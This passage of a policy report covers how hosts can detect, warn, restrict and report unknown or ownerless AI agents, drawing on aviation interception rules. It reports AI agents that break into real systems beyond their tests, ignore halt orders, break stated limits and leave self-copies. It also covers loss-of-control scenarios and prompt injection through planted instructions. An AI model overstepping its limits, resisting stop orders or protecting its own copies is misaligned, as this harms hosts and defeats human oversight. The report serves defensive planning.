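A host that can't find the deployer, or gets no answer, can turn to companies whose services the agent uses. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop said model providers, resellers, cloud companies and API platforms (services that other software calls) might hold records and the means to fix a problem. The participants wanted contracts to require these companies to report incidents and supply evidence. Such contracts would help a host with its own suppliers, but the host has no contract with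 the company whose machine an intruder rented and has to rely on that company's abuse desk.

| Whom to call | What it can switch off | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The account or key through which the agent uses the model | A model that runs on other people's machines |
| The cloud or hosting company | The rented machine, its storage and the customer's account | Parts of the agent at other companies |
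| The network provider | Traffic to or from an address | An agent that moves to another address |
| A national response team | Usually nothing directly, but it can alert those who can | An agent whose other contacts do not respond |
| The police | Servers they can seize with legal authority | Servers abroad, without help from that country |

The cloud company is usually the best party to contact first, because the intruder's network address can be traced to it. The company can disconnect a machine without knowing what model is involved. The host should ask the company to save a copy of the machine's disk and memory rather than delete everything, since the machine may hold evidence or belong to another victim, such as Modal's customer.

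The model's provider can do more, if the host can identify it. Closing one account may stop every agent that uses it. Only a handful of companies test the most capable agents, so a host that can't identify the model could send all of them the same short notice. The notice would give the times, the network addresses and the names of the systems the intruder touched, but no passwords. Each company could then search its own transcripts for the host's name. This would have been easy to try in July. Such a notice won't identify a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer.

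Blocking addresses is less precise, because several customers may share one address. The July agents also sent much of their traffic through public services that a network provider could not block without harming other users.

A national response team is most useful as a go-between, since laboratories may report intrusions to it, as they did in India. CISA's draft national plan for the United States (2024) divides the work into helping the victim's systems recover, pursuing whoever is responsible, supplying intelligence, and the victim's own response. A host needs help with its systems and with finding the deployer, and may have to approach a different agency for each. The police can demand records that a cloud company refuses to give a stranger, but legal process is likely to take far longer than an intrusion. How far any of these bodies can compel a company to act depends on national law.

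### Agents with no deployer left

An agent that has lost its deployer may still depend on someone else who can stop it. For example, if a firm goes bankrupt while running a price-collecting agent on rented machines, the cloud company that owns the machines can switch them off.

An agent that copies itself is harder to stop, and how hard depends on what it copies. The scaffolding fits on almost any machine, but if the agent copies only that, it still needs a provider's model, and the provider can refuse to serve it. An agent that also copies the weights, or uses a model that anyone can download, needs only a powerful enough computer.

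Suppose copies of the agent are running at ten cloud companies, and each company has a 90% chance of finding and removing its copy. If the chances are independent, all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time. In the other 65% of cases, at least one copy survives and can spread again.

No one has the authority to make the ten companies act together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by who governs the agents in them. An organisation that runs every agent can act on the whole system. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can do so alone. Public infrastructure has no central governing authority, and the available controls depend on collective action.

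Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that deploy agents, and assume that an organisation governs at least one agent in any interaction they study. Their analysis therefore does not cover an ownerless agent that attacks an ordinary website. They identify who could act on the risks they do study, and where nobody can, but make no policy recommendations.

### Circuit-breakers and emergency shutdowns

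In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes measures for governments and international bodies. He considers only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A response can help only if regaining control is possible, so he wants governments to prepare, for example with physical switches for quickly shutting down energy infrastructure.

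He separates accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. In an accident, agents from several companies might compete for money or electricity faster than people can intervene. Breaking the connection between them ends the problem, so he recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. A system that resists control adapts to each measure against it. In that case, he recommends that people authorise increasingly severe measures and keep them in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

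| Severity | Accident | System that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international response |
| Class 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

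Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system may leave dormant copies of itself on many devices. If a government restored the networks before removing those copies, the incident could start again. The ten cloud companies have the same problem on a smaller scale.

Hosts and laboratories already use the mildest measures, such as isolating machines and ending runs. The principle of a circuit-breaker is also well established, since stock exchanges have long used trading halts and nuclear plants have emergency shutdown systems. But no government is publicly known to have shut down networks or power to stop an AI agent, and the proposals for Classes 1 and 2 remain untested.

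Shutdowns would also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that cutting power could affect life-support equipment, and that action across borders would require either other countries' cooperation or a violation of their sovereignty. He does not explain how to detect such an incident or verify that it is real. In 2026 most of the known hosts failed to detect a single intruder, so a government might well have to decide on a shutdown with very poor information.

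### Ball's case against a ban

Ball thinks ownerless agents are inevitable. In Hyperdimensional, he calls them "self-sovereign", a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. Such agents pay for their own computing and can move between providers. The July agents did not copy their weights or look for computers to replace OpenAI's, so they were not self-sovereign in this sense.

Ball argues that any capable agent with a long-term goal has reason to protect its money, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would make the goal harder to achieve. Better training might prevent this in one company's models, but no one can impose it on every AI company. And some people, a few of them wealthy, have told Ball that they intend to release such agents on purpose. That last point is hard to answer, since one determined person might be enough. But it does not establish how many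 ownerless agents there will be, and Ball himself is unsure. Running a large model is expensive, and agents competing for online work might earn barely enough to keep going.

Ball would not ban all ownerless agents. An agent that can't earn money lawfully has more reason to steal it, so he fears a ban would push harmless agents into crime. He proposes that every agent carry a permanent identifier, tied to its owner if it has one. Ownerless agents that committed crimes would be blacklisted and lose access to their assets. Ball would also make it hard for any ownerless agent to buy property or operate machinery, and would ban anonymous accounts with access to large-scale computing.

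Nobody has built such a system, and Ball thinks the necessary technology is far from ready. Enforcement would also be difficult. If each identifier belongs to a single copy, a blacklisted agent might copy itself and register the copy. Ball considers blacklisting every ownerless agent that runs on the same model, but this would punish agents that had done nothing wrong. The threat of frozen assets would work best on agents that pay for their own computing. An agent that runs on stolen computing time, as the operators in the Symantec case planned for theirs, may have no account to freeze.

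## Fourth view: warn first and restrict by degrees

Immediately containing every unknown agent shuts out many harmless ones, but a host can't count on an agent to identify itself or on its deployer to answer the phone. People who hold the fourth view would therefore match the response to what the agent does, starting with mild measures that the host can easily undo. A response ladder is a fixed order of measures with a stated condition for moving up or down. Air forces follow a comparable sequence when they intercept an unidentified aircraft.

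### Why start gently

Most unknown agents are probably not attackers, since much of the growth in agent traffic comes from people using agents to do tasks for them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, cites network data showing that crawling triggered by users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. The security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, although crawlers that collect training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic (Fortune, 2026). None of these figures counts attackers, so they don't show how likely a particular visitor is to be hostile.

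Many sites already treat all automated visitors alike. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro and colleagues, 2026) describes site operators who can't tell helpful agents from harmful ones and so refuse anything that looks automated, including legitimate services. This gives agents little reason to disclose what they are. In September 2026, Schneier published an email apparently written by an AI agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. According to the email, sites refused a bot that declared itself just as they refused one that didn't. Nobody has confirmed who wrote the email, but the complaint is plausible.

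Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that shuts down a trading agent halfway through a series of trades and is left exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have covered. On a smaller scale, if the railway ends the session after the passenger's assistant has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one, the passenger has no ticket.

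A warning is a few lines of text that software can send immediately. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) explains that posted terms and technical barriers work together against agents, so a warning may also help the host in court. The main drawback is the delay while the host waits for an answer, and how much that matters depends on what the agent can do in the meantime.

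### Graduated containment in MI9

Wang and colleagues at Barclays, a bank, developed MI9, a framework for supervising an organisation's own AI agents while they work. Software records each agent's plans, actions and messages, and compares them with the organisation's rules and the agent's usual behaviour. When something looks wrong, MI9 applies one of four levels of containment. It shuts the agent down only for critical violations that the four levels have failed to control.

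The organisation sets its own thresholds. In an investment bank example, a trading agent gets closer monitoring if it departs from its strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses tools if it makes a trade it has no permission to make, and goes into isolation if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. MI9 also scores each agent's autonomy, adaptability and memory, and treats more capable agents more strictly for the same violation.

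A host can't apply all of this to a stranger, because it sees only the agent's requests and controls only its own systems:

| MI9 level | With the organisation's own agent | With a stranger's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Record plans and actions, and have a person approve risky decisions | Record requests, since the plans stay with the deployer |
| Planning intervention | Let the agent finish its task but block new goals | Let the session finish but refuse a new one |
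| Tool restriction | Withdraw tools or make them read-only | Withdraw access to the host's own functions, such as uploading |
| Execution isolation | Move the agent to a simulated environment | Send its requests to an isolated copy of the service |

Two of Wang and colleagues' design choices do carry over. They want the system to explain its restrictions to the agent, because an agent that meets unexplained errors may get stuck in a loop. They also extend restrictions to an agent's sub-agents, which could otherwise continue the forbidden work. A host can do much the same by restricting every session that uses the same account.

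MI9's rule checker is designed to miss a violation occasionally rather than halt legitimate work by mistake. A bank can accept that for agents it has chosen and tested, but a host knows nothing about a stranger's agent and should tolerate fewer missed violations when the possible harm is serious.

The evidence for MI9 is limited. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 scenarios written by language models, which also generated the logs and scored the results. They report that it detected 99.81% of violations and blocked about 58% of attempts. The test supports the idea that recording an agent's plans reveals more than recording its actions alone. It doesn't establish that graduated containment works on real agents, let alone unknown ones.

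### A ladder for strangers

The ladder below is an illustration for a host such as a model hub.

| Rung | Trigger | Action | Time allowed | Who decides | How the agent comes back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | An unknown agent does only what any visitor may do | Log its requests in full and send the logs to a separate system | One day | Software | Ordinary logging after a day without trouble |
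| Ask for identification | It starts adding content, or works much faster than a person | Ask for a signature or a contact, and keep new uploads unpublished | 10 minutes | Software | A valid signature or a deployer who answers |
| Warn | It breaks a posted rule or tries to open something private | Name the rule and a contact in the reply, and alert the deployer or account owner | 5 minutes | Software, with wording that staff have approved | It stops, and somebody explains the mistake |
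| Slow down | It carries on, but risks only nuisance or heavy load | Cap its requests | 15 minutes | Software, which also alerts the person on call | An hour within the cap |
| Confine | It tests private areas again after a warning | Limit the account to an isolated copy with no credentials and no outgoing connections | 1 hour | Software at first, then the person on call | The owner confirms the agent and corrects it |
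| Expel | It runs its own commands on the host's machines, or uses a credential that nobody gave it | End its sessions, revoke the credentials and isolate affected machines | None | Software for one account, a person for anything that stops a service | New credentials, a closed route and a trial period under observation |
| Report outside | Other parties may be at risk, or the law requires a report | Tell the deployer, its providers, other victims and the authorities | The legal deadline at most | A named manager | A correction if the cause proves harmless |

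Most of the measures come from published sources. Observing, confining and the general idea of restricting by degrees follow MI9. Asking for identification draws on the schemes for signed requests, and hosts have long capped the number of requests a visitor may make. The expulsion measures are those that CISA and other agencies recommend against intruders. Both NIST's general guide and the agencies' ten practices include outside reporting. The warning step is the newest, although researchers have begun to test it.

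No published standard sets the order of the steps, the time limits, who decides, or most of the conditions for returning to a milder step. A host should adjust these to its own service. How sure it must be before moving to a stricter step depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

At the observation stage, the host can also run an easy test for whether the visitor is a language model. Miessler, who writes about security, suggests putting an instruction in robots.txt that only a language model would read and follow. He would have the model run a harmless command and send back the result. A more cautious host could ask it only to open a particular page. An agent that opens the page is probably a language model, but a language model might also ignore the instruction.

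The host starts at the most restrictive step whose trigger the agent has already met, even if that means skipping earlier steps. If the host had to start at the first step and wait out every time limit, 30 minutes would pass between asking an agent to identify itself and confining it. The attacker at the American high school gained administrator rights in only seven minutes. If an agent has done nothing more than fail to answer, the host only caps its requests and holds its uploads, because most honest agents can't yet identify themselves.

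### One case, run twice

Suppose a small speech software company called Marlow has an account on a model hub. An agent that gives no name logs in with Marlow's access token (a long password for programs) and starts uploading files. The host can't tell whether Marlow sent the agent.

| Time | Marlow's own agent, badly configured | An intruder with Marlow's stolen token |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | It uploads 40 files in two minutes. The host asks for identification and keeps the files unpublished. | The same |
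| 14:02 | It requests three private projects that belong to other customers. The host refuses, warns it and telephones Marlow, but nobody answers. | The same |
| 14:04 | It goes on uploading. | One of the files runs commands on the isolated machine that scans uploads. The host goes straight to expulsion. |
| 14:07 | It is still uploading quickly, so the host caps its requests. | Somebody tries a planted password from the scanning machine at another address. The host blocks the address and searches for other footholds. |
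| 14:12 | It requests two more private projects. The host confines it. | The host revokes Marlow's remaining credentials as a precaution. |
| 14:30 | Marlow's engineer returns the call. The agent was checking every link in an old document, and she corrects the list. | Marlow's engineer returns the call and knows nothing about an agent. The host informs the police and other customers who may be at risk. |
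| 15:30 | After an hour without trouble, the host publishes the files and goes back to observing. | Marlow has a new token, and the host watches its account closely. |

The two agents' logs are identical until 14:04. The file that runs commands distinguishes them, since a wrong list of links could not produce it. The host then skips the two remaining steps before expulsion, because slowing down an agent that is already running commands would only give it more time.

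The outcome depends heavily on the host's decision at 14:00, before it had any reason for suspicion, to keep the uploads away from its main systems. If the hub had processed each file on arrival, as Hugging Face's servers processed the malicious dataset in July, the intruder could have been running commands on a production machine before the host sent its warning. Warning first and restricting by degrees is safe only if the agent can't do anything irreversible in the early stages.

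On the first view, the host would have revoked Marlow's token at 14:02. This would have gained two minutes against the intruder, but in the case of Marlow's own agent it would have cut off every other program that used the same token, perhaps including the one that delivers Marlow's software to customers.

A patient intruder would be harder to catch. If it stopped at the first warning and made no further mistakes, its logs would look like those of a well-behaved agent, and the host would learn of the intrusion only from Marlow. The host should therefore still call Marlow, the account's owner, even after the agent has obeyed. It should use the telephone number it has on file, since an intruder with Marlow's token may be reading Marlow's email too.

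### Do agents obey posted rules?

The ladder loses some of its value if agents ignore warnings. The oldest test is whether they respect robots.txt, which is voluntary.

TollBit measures how often AI bots disregard robots.txt, and it has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells publishers tools for controlling AI visitors. Its *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26% of requests from AI bots went against robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier level. Digiday reports that the share was 30% by the last quarter of that year. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* cites TollBit's finding that, in the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. That figure measures something different, so it isn't evidence of an improvement.

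Much of this non-compliance is company policy. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT opens a page because a user asked a question. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed its earlier wording on compliance on 9 December 2025, and that Google took a similar position in March 2026. Perplexity has the same policy, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect robots.txt. TollBit counts every visit to a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the company's policy.

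A visit to a disallowed page is weak evidence of hostility, because the agent may belong to a large company that thinks the rule was written for a different kind of visitor.

Terms of service have done little better. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six AI agents to copy the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid automated copying. Given only the plain request, five of the six agents obeyed almost none of the bans, and the best, Grok, obeyed 11%. When the request included links to the site's robots.txt and terms, the agents usually opened them but still obeyed the bans only 5% to 42% of the time.

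Compliance rose when the researchers pasted the full rules into the user's request and added that the agent was legally required to obey. Five agents then complied with about 60% to 86% of the bans, and Qwen with 14%. But a website can't write its terms into the user's request, so the results for links are a better guide to what a host can expect.

The agents' stated reasons suggest that hosts should state a rule in both robots.txt and their terms if they want agents to notice it. Agents gave a reason in about two-fifths of the violations that the researchers sampled. In 70% of those cases, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 had put their ban only in the terms.

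People often ignored bans too. In a comparison with 180 participants, those given the plain request respected 49% of them. They also declined to copy 39% of the sites that had no ban, so some of their compliance was probably general caution. An agent that avoids every site doesn't help hosts that want visitors. When told to ignore a site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused on nearly every site, including 98.5% of those that had no ban.

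### Warnings addressed to the agent

A notice shown to an agent as it enters is closer to what the ladder requires. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested a standard notice called the Recuse Signal, which a server shows when an agent logs in. The notice can tell the agent to leave ("deny"), to slow down ("throttle") or to proceed but take note ("warn"). The agents had working passwords and the innocent task of checking how much disk space was free.

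When ordered to leave, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Llama 3.3 usually did not engage with the notice. None of the agents left when told only to slow down or take note, so they distinguished between the three orders.

However, agents told only to slow down behaved like agents that had received no notice, and in 100 runs no agent passed an advisory warning on to its user. A host should therefore impose its own cap on requests and tell the agent plainly to stop, since a polite advisory is unlikely to reach the user.

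Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. Munirathinam sent a halt order to two OpenAI models after their first or second command, and neither stopped in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in command output, which is where a host would have to put it. They acknowledged it every time it appeared as a message in the conversation, but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the order in command output.

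In a further test, he added a program to the scaffolding that looked for the halt order and ended the run itself. It worked in all 120 runs, compared with 23% when the models decided whether to stop. That is to be expected, since the program simply cuts the loop, but only the deployer can install it.

Munirathinam worked alone with small samples, and most of the models tested are well behind today's best. Newer models may do better or worse. The finding that models differ widely is more likely to stay useful, because a host seldom knows which model it is warning.

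### Signs that a system was real or out of bounds

The agents that strayed from tests in 2026 saw many signs that they were in the wrong place. OpenAI's agents kept looking for new routes after the company closed earlier ones. One of Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of its exercise, and Anthropic later blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. But Raftari notes that another Anthropic model, used for internal research, stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

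By Google's account, Gemini stopped each time only after getting in, which suggests that even an agent that recognises its mistake may do so too late for the host. These cases are also weak evidence about warnings, because no host is known to have told the agents to leave.

A controlled test gives a better idea of how agents weigh a boundary against a goal. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 30 hacking tasks with stated limits, and built each task so that the agent could succeed only by breaking those limits. Depending on the model, agents stayed within the limits in 34% to 87% of runs. The most obedient model was also among the least capable, so it may have had fewer chances to misbehave. Wording the limits formally worked no better overall than making a casual request.

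Real tasks usually have a permitted solution, and agents should break the rules less often when one exists. The limits also came from the agents' own instructions, which they have more reason to follow than a stranger's notice. Agents sometimes noticed their mistake only afterwards. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the forbidden answer but did not hand it in. As with Gemini, the intrusion on the host would already have happened.

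Agents may respond better to the person they work for. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without permission, despite an explicit instruction to stand down. It halted when its user noticed and wrote "Stop". This is a single incident, but it supports sending every warning to the deployer or account owner as well as to the agent.

### Genuine warnings and planted instructions

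A warning from a host looks much like a prompt injection, because in both a stranger tells the agent to abandon its user's task. Training agents to resist prompt injections may therefore also make them ignore genuine warnings.

Obeying every notice would be no better, because somebody who wanted to hurt a shop could post a customer review saying that automated visitors must leave, and agents would take their users' business elsewhere. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) lists forged policies and approvals among the ways to mislead an agent about what it may do, and says that checking where a document came from can reveal the forgery. But agents don't check reliably. Imperial and colleagues found that when the request already contained a site's rules, most of the agents almost stopped looking at the site's own copy, so they could have missed false rules pasted in by a user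 or attacker.

Some hosts make matters worse by planting instructions themselves. A second email in Schneier's post, also apparently from an AI agent, describes a survey of 257 online communities that require an application to join. Eight had put instructions for language models in the form, such as a request to answer a sum, to recognise and reject applications written by AI. These tricks catch some unwanted applicants, but they give developers another reason to train agents to ignore any website text addressed to them.

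Authenticating a host's warning would help, because an agent could then treat it differently from a comment that anyone might have written. The Recuse Signal has fields for a reference number, a contact and an expiry time, but Munirathinam describes no signature and accepts that a malicious server could misuse the notice. In a more secure version, the host could sign the notice and the deployer could check the signature, reversing the scheme for signed requests.

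Suppose the library wants Folio's bibliography agent to stop searching. It signs a short notice with its private key and publishes the matching public key on its website. The notice contains the library's address, the session it applies to, the order to stop, the reason, an expiry time, a one-time number and a telephone number. The library sends the notice outside the page, in a reserved part of its reply where readers cannot post comments.

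Folio's scaffolding looks for such notices before the model sees the page. It fetches the library's public key, checks the signature, and confirms that the notice comes from the site the agent is visiting, hasn't expired and hasn't been used before. If the notice passes, the scaffolding pauses the agent's work at the library and alerts Folio's staff. The model doesn't have to decide whether to believe the notice, and it can't finish the task first.

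The notice channel should allow only orders to stop or leave. If an intruder took over the library's systems and signed false notices, those notices could then at worst keep agents away from the library. If the channel also allowed orders to upload files or run commands, an attacker could use it to steal an agent's files or make the agent run harmful commands.

Such a channel could also reach a deployer whom the host can't identify, because the notice returns to the deployer with the agent's results. If Hugging Face had sent a notice in July and OpenAI's scaffolding had checked for it, somebody at OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion that weekend. However, the agents worked through other machines and public services, which might have dropped the notice. Deployers would also have to install the check before an agent enters a system without authorisation, and a criminal would leave it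 out.

### Does a warning help an attacker?

An attacker who receives a warning may hide, delete evidence or hurry to finish before the host shuts him out. This is a good reason not to warn an intruder that has already broken in. On the ladder, the host expels an intruder without warning if it runs commands or uses a stolen credential.

The objection is weaker for the milder responses. An attacker already learns from a refused request that access failed, and a warning adds little if software sends the same text to everyone who breaks the same rule. Hundreds of harmless visitors may receive that text every day, so it doesn't reveal whether a person is watching. The host can also save its logs before it sends anything.

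A useful warning says which rule the agent broke and whom to contact. It shouldn't explain how the host found out or which other areas the host monitors, because an honest deployer can correct the mistake without those details.

A patient intruder could still use the warnings to learn how much it can do without being slowed down, and then stay just below that level. A host can make this harder by varying its caps and counting warnings across all accounts, but can't prevent it entirely. The host accepts this risk to avoid cutting off customers like Marlow, but it should accept less risk where a single undetected intruder could do great harm.

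## Whether the rules for intercepting aircraft are a good model

When an aircraft enters a country's airspace without permission, the air force often can't tell whether it is lost, hijacked or hostile. A host that finds an unknown agent has much the same problem. States have spent decades agreeing how to identify and redirect a stray aircraft without destroying it, so their rules are an obvious precedent for warning an agent first and restricting it gradually. Even so, air defences have shot down airliners by mistake, and the rules depend on conditions that computing lacks.

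### Sovereignty and registration

Under the *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. A state may close areas for military necessity or public safety, but it must keep them reasonable in size and tell other states where they are. A private flight from another member state may cross its airspace without asking first, but a scheduled airline service needs permission.

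Hosts could use this distinction. The library could let any agent read a few catalogue pages unannounced, but ask Folio, whose agent comes back every day for thousands of pages, to make an arrangement first.

Every aircraft on an international flight carries registration marks. An owner can validly register one in only one state at a time, and that state must tell any other member state on request who owns the aircraft. An air force that can read the marks can therefore find out who is responsible, which a host can seldom do for an agent.

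An aircraft that flies without a pilot on board needs special permission from each state it crosses. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, applies this rule to fully autonomous aircraft as well as remotely piloted ones, as Fiallos notes in a study published by Leiden University. Under ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), Annex 2 to the Convention, the operator of a remotely piloted aircraft normally applies at least seven days ahead. The application includes contact details, proof of insurance and a plan for losing the control link. A host could usefully ask a deployer for a similar plan before admitting an agent that will work unattended.

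### Transponders and identification zones

A transponder is a radio device that answers a radar signal with a code. Air traffic controllers use the code to match a dot on the screen with a flight plan. Many aircraft also broadcast their identity and position without needing a radar signal. Neither method proves identity, because a pilot can switch the equipment off or enter a false code.

Military aircraft carry a system called identification friend or foe, which can send an encrypted reply. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is probably friendly, but the lack of one doesn't show that it is an enemy, since an airliner can't send the reply and a friendly aircraft's equipment may have failed. Air defence staff therefore use separate labels for unknown and hostile aircraft. Hosts should also keep these labels separate for agents that don't sign their requests.

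An air defence identification zone is an area where a state asks aircraft to identify themselves, usually by filing a flight plan, keeping in radio contact and using a transponder. Many zones extend beyond the state's own airspace, which gives the state more time to react. No treaty specifically provides for these zones, and some states manage without them. According to *ENR 1.12 Interception of Civil Aircraft* (2024), published by the Dutch air traffic control organisation LVNL, the Netherlands needs no special identification areas because its military and civilian controllers identify aircraft together.

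The closest equivalent for a host is a holding area, such as the one where the model hub kept Marlow's uploads unpublished. But a host can't extend the holding area beyond its own systems, because it has no right to question an agent on somebody else's machine.

### How an interception proceeds

ICAO treats interception as a last resort. The military first tries to identify the aircraft through civilian air traffic control. If it sends up a fighter, the pilot's task is to identify the aircraft and, if necessary, guide it back to its route, out of the country, away from a prohibited area or to an airport.

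ICAO recommends that the fighter approach the intercepted aircraft from behind and take up a position slightly above, ahead and to the left of it, at first no closer than 300 metres. The fighter should then move in gently, only as close as it needs to identify the aircraft, and leave in a shallow dive. It should stop transmitting its altitude within at least 37 km of the aircraft. Otherwise the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system might trigger a sudden manoeuvre, which the fighter pilot could mistake for hostility.

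Hosts can misread automatic behaviour in the same way. When a host blocks an agent's request, the scaffolding may retry it, or the model may look for another way to finish its task. In the host's logs, this looks like an attempt to get round the block. If the host explains the refusal, an honest agent has less reason to keep trying, so persistence becomes better evidence of bad intent.

The fighter's pilot rocks the wings and flashes the lights to tell the other pilot, "You have been intercepted. Follow me." The intercepted pilot replies with the same signal and follows. If the fighter makes an abrupt climbing turn away, the intercepted aircraft may proceed. The intercepted pilot can also signal distress or an inability to comply. Forces on the ground can warn an aircraft about to enter a restricted area by firing a shell every ten seconds that bursts into red and green lights. Like an automatic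 refusal page, this warning works even when no one knows who the visitor is.

Both pilots can talk on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz. If they have no common language, they use a short list of English phrases with a set pronunciation and send each one twice. States publish the list in their own rules, such as AirNav Ireland's *ENR 1.12 Interception Of Civil Aircraft* (2026).

An intercepted pilot must immediately follow the fighter's instructions. If somebody else gives a conflicting order by radio, the pilot asks for clarification but keeps following the fighter's instructions in the meantime. This is sensible because the pilot can see the fighter, while anyone with a radio could have given the other order. An agent can't see who sent a notice, so a stop notice needs a signature.

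### Flight 007 and Article 3 bis

On 31 August 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. According to Sayle's *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993), the airliner was 360 miles off its scheduled course. Standard interception signals had existed since 1975, but the Soviet forces did not follow the procedure.

In its 1993 report, ICAO found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. When the airliner climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, they took this for evasion. Nobody called it on 121.5 MHz or any other radio frequency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *More Facts on Flight 007*, nobody asked a civilian air traffic centre to query its transponder either, which would have shown that it was an airliner. The fighter pilot fired warning shots without tracer,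 so the crew probably couldn't see them. He also saw that the aircraft's navigation lights were on, although he had been told to expect a spy plane flying without lights.

In May 1984, ICAO's member states adopted Article 3 bis as an amendment to the Chicago Convention. Under ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984), states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board during an interception. The article does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence.

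The same article confirms that a state may order an aircraft to land if it has entered without authority or the state has reasonable grounds to think somebody is misusing it. The aircraft must obey, and its home state must punish disobedience severely. Each state also agrees to publish its rules on interception. In effect, states accepted a limit on force together with a duty on pilots to obey, but a host has no comparable right to be obeyed when it warns an agent.

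### How the Vincennes misidentified flight 655

Four years later, the United States made a similar mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles at it. The attack killed 290 people, according to ADST, which records American diplomats' recollections.

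The airliner was transmitting a civilian code. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* traces the confusion to another aircraft, which was sending a military code while still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator on the Vincennes attributed that code to the airliner. The ship also picked up the airliner's own signal, but the officer coordinating air defence continued to identify the plane as military because Iranian warplanes were known to send both codes. Snopes reports that the consoles showed only the civilian-type signal coming from the airliner, which fits this explanation.

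The officer asked a sailor to check the flight schedule, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The crew then tried the radio. Snopes counts seven warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, while other accounts give ten. None went out on the air traffic control frequencies, where the airline's pilots were most likely to respond, and the crew took the pilots' silence as a sign of aggression. The crew also thought the aircraft was descending at a fighter's speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that it was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that investigators blamed sailors who had misread the data, not the ship's radar and computers.

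A host could make each of these errors. The operator's mistake resembles blaming Modal's customer for the July intrusion. A search of a host's lists of approved agents and planned security tests could fail as the search of the schedule did. These lists are useless in an emergency unless staff can search them in seconds and all the times are in one time zone.

The radio calls are the closest parallel. Munirathinam's tests showed that a model may overlook an order in one channel and acknowledge it in another. A host therefore learns little when an agent carries on after a warning sent through a channel it barely attends to.

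In both disasters, the people in charge settled on an explanation early and then interpreted new evidence to fit it. A host can guard against this by having someone who has not heard the first explanation read the raw logs before the team does anything drastic.

### The model applied to computing

The table is an illustration. It pairs each part of the aviation system with its nearest equivalent for a host.

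| In aviation | Nearest equivalent in computing | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign airspace and published prohibited areas | Private systems, logins and posted rules | Well for private systems, less well for pages open to everyone |
| Registration marks and transponders | Agent credentials | Partly: few agents have them, and thieves can steal keys |
| Identification zone | Holding area for new accounts and uploads | Well, but only inside the host's own systems |
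| Check with civilian air traffic control | Call to the account owner, cloud company or laboratory | Partly: nobody keeps a record of every agent in operation |
| Fighter's visual check | Detailed log of what the agent does | Partly: the log rarely shows who launched it |
| Signals, emergency frequency and set phrases | Stop notice in a standard form | Not yet: there is no agreed form |
| Escort to a suitable airport | Isolated copy of the service, or a pause at a safe point | Well, if the host has prepared it |
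| Ban on weapons against civil aircraft | Limits on measures that harm uninvolved users | For a different reason, since nobody is on board |
| Inquiry with observers from the aircraft's home state | Joint review by host and deployer | Partly: the deployer has to cooperate |

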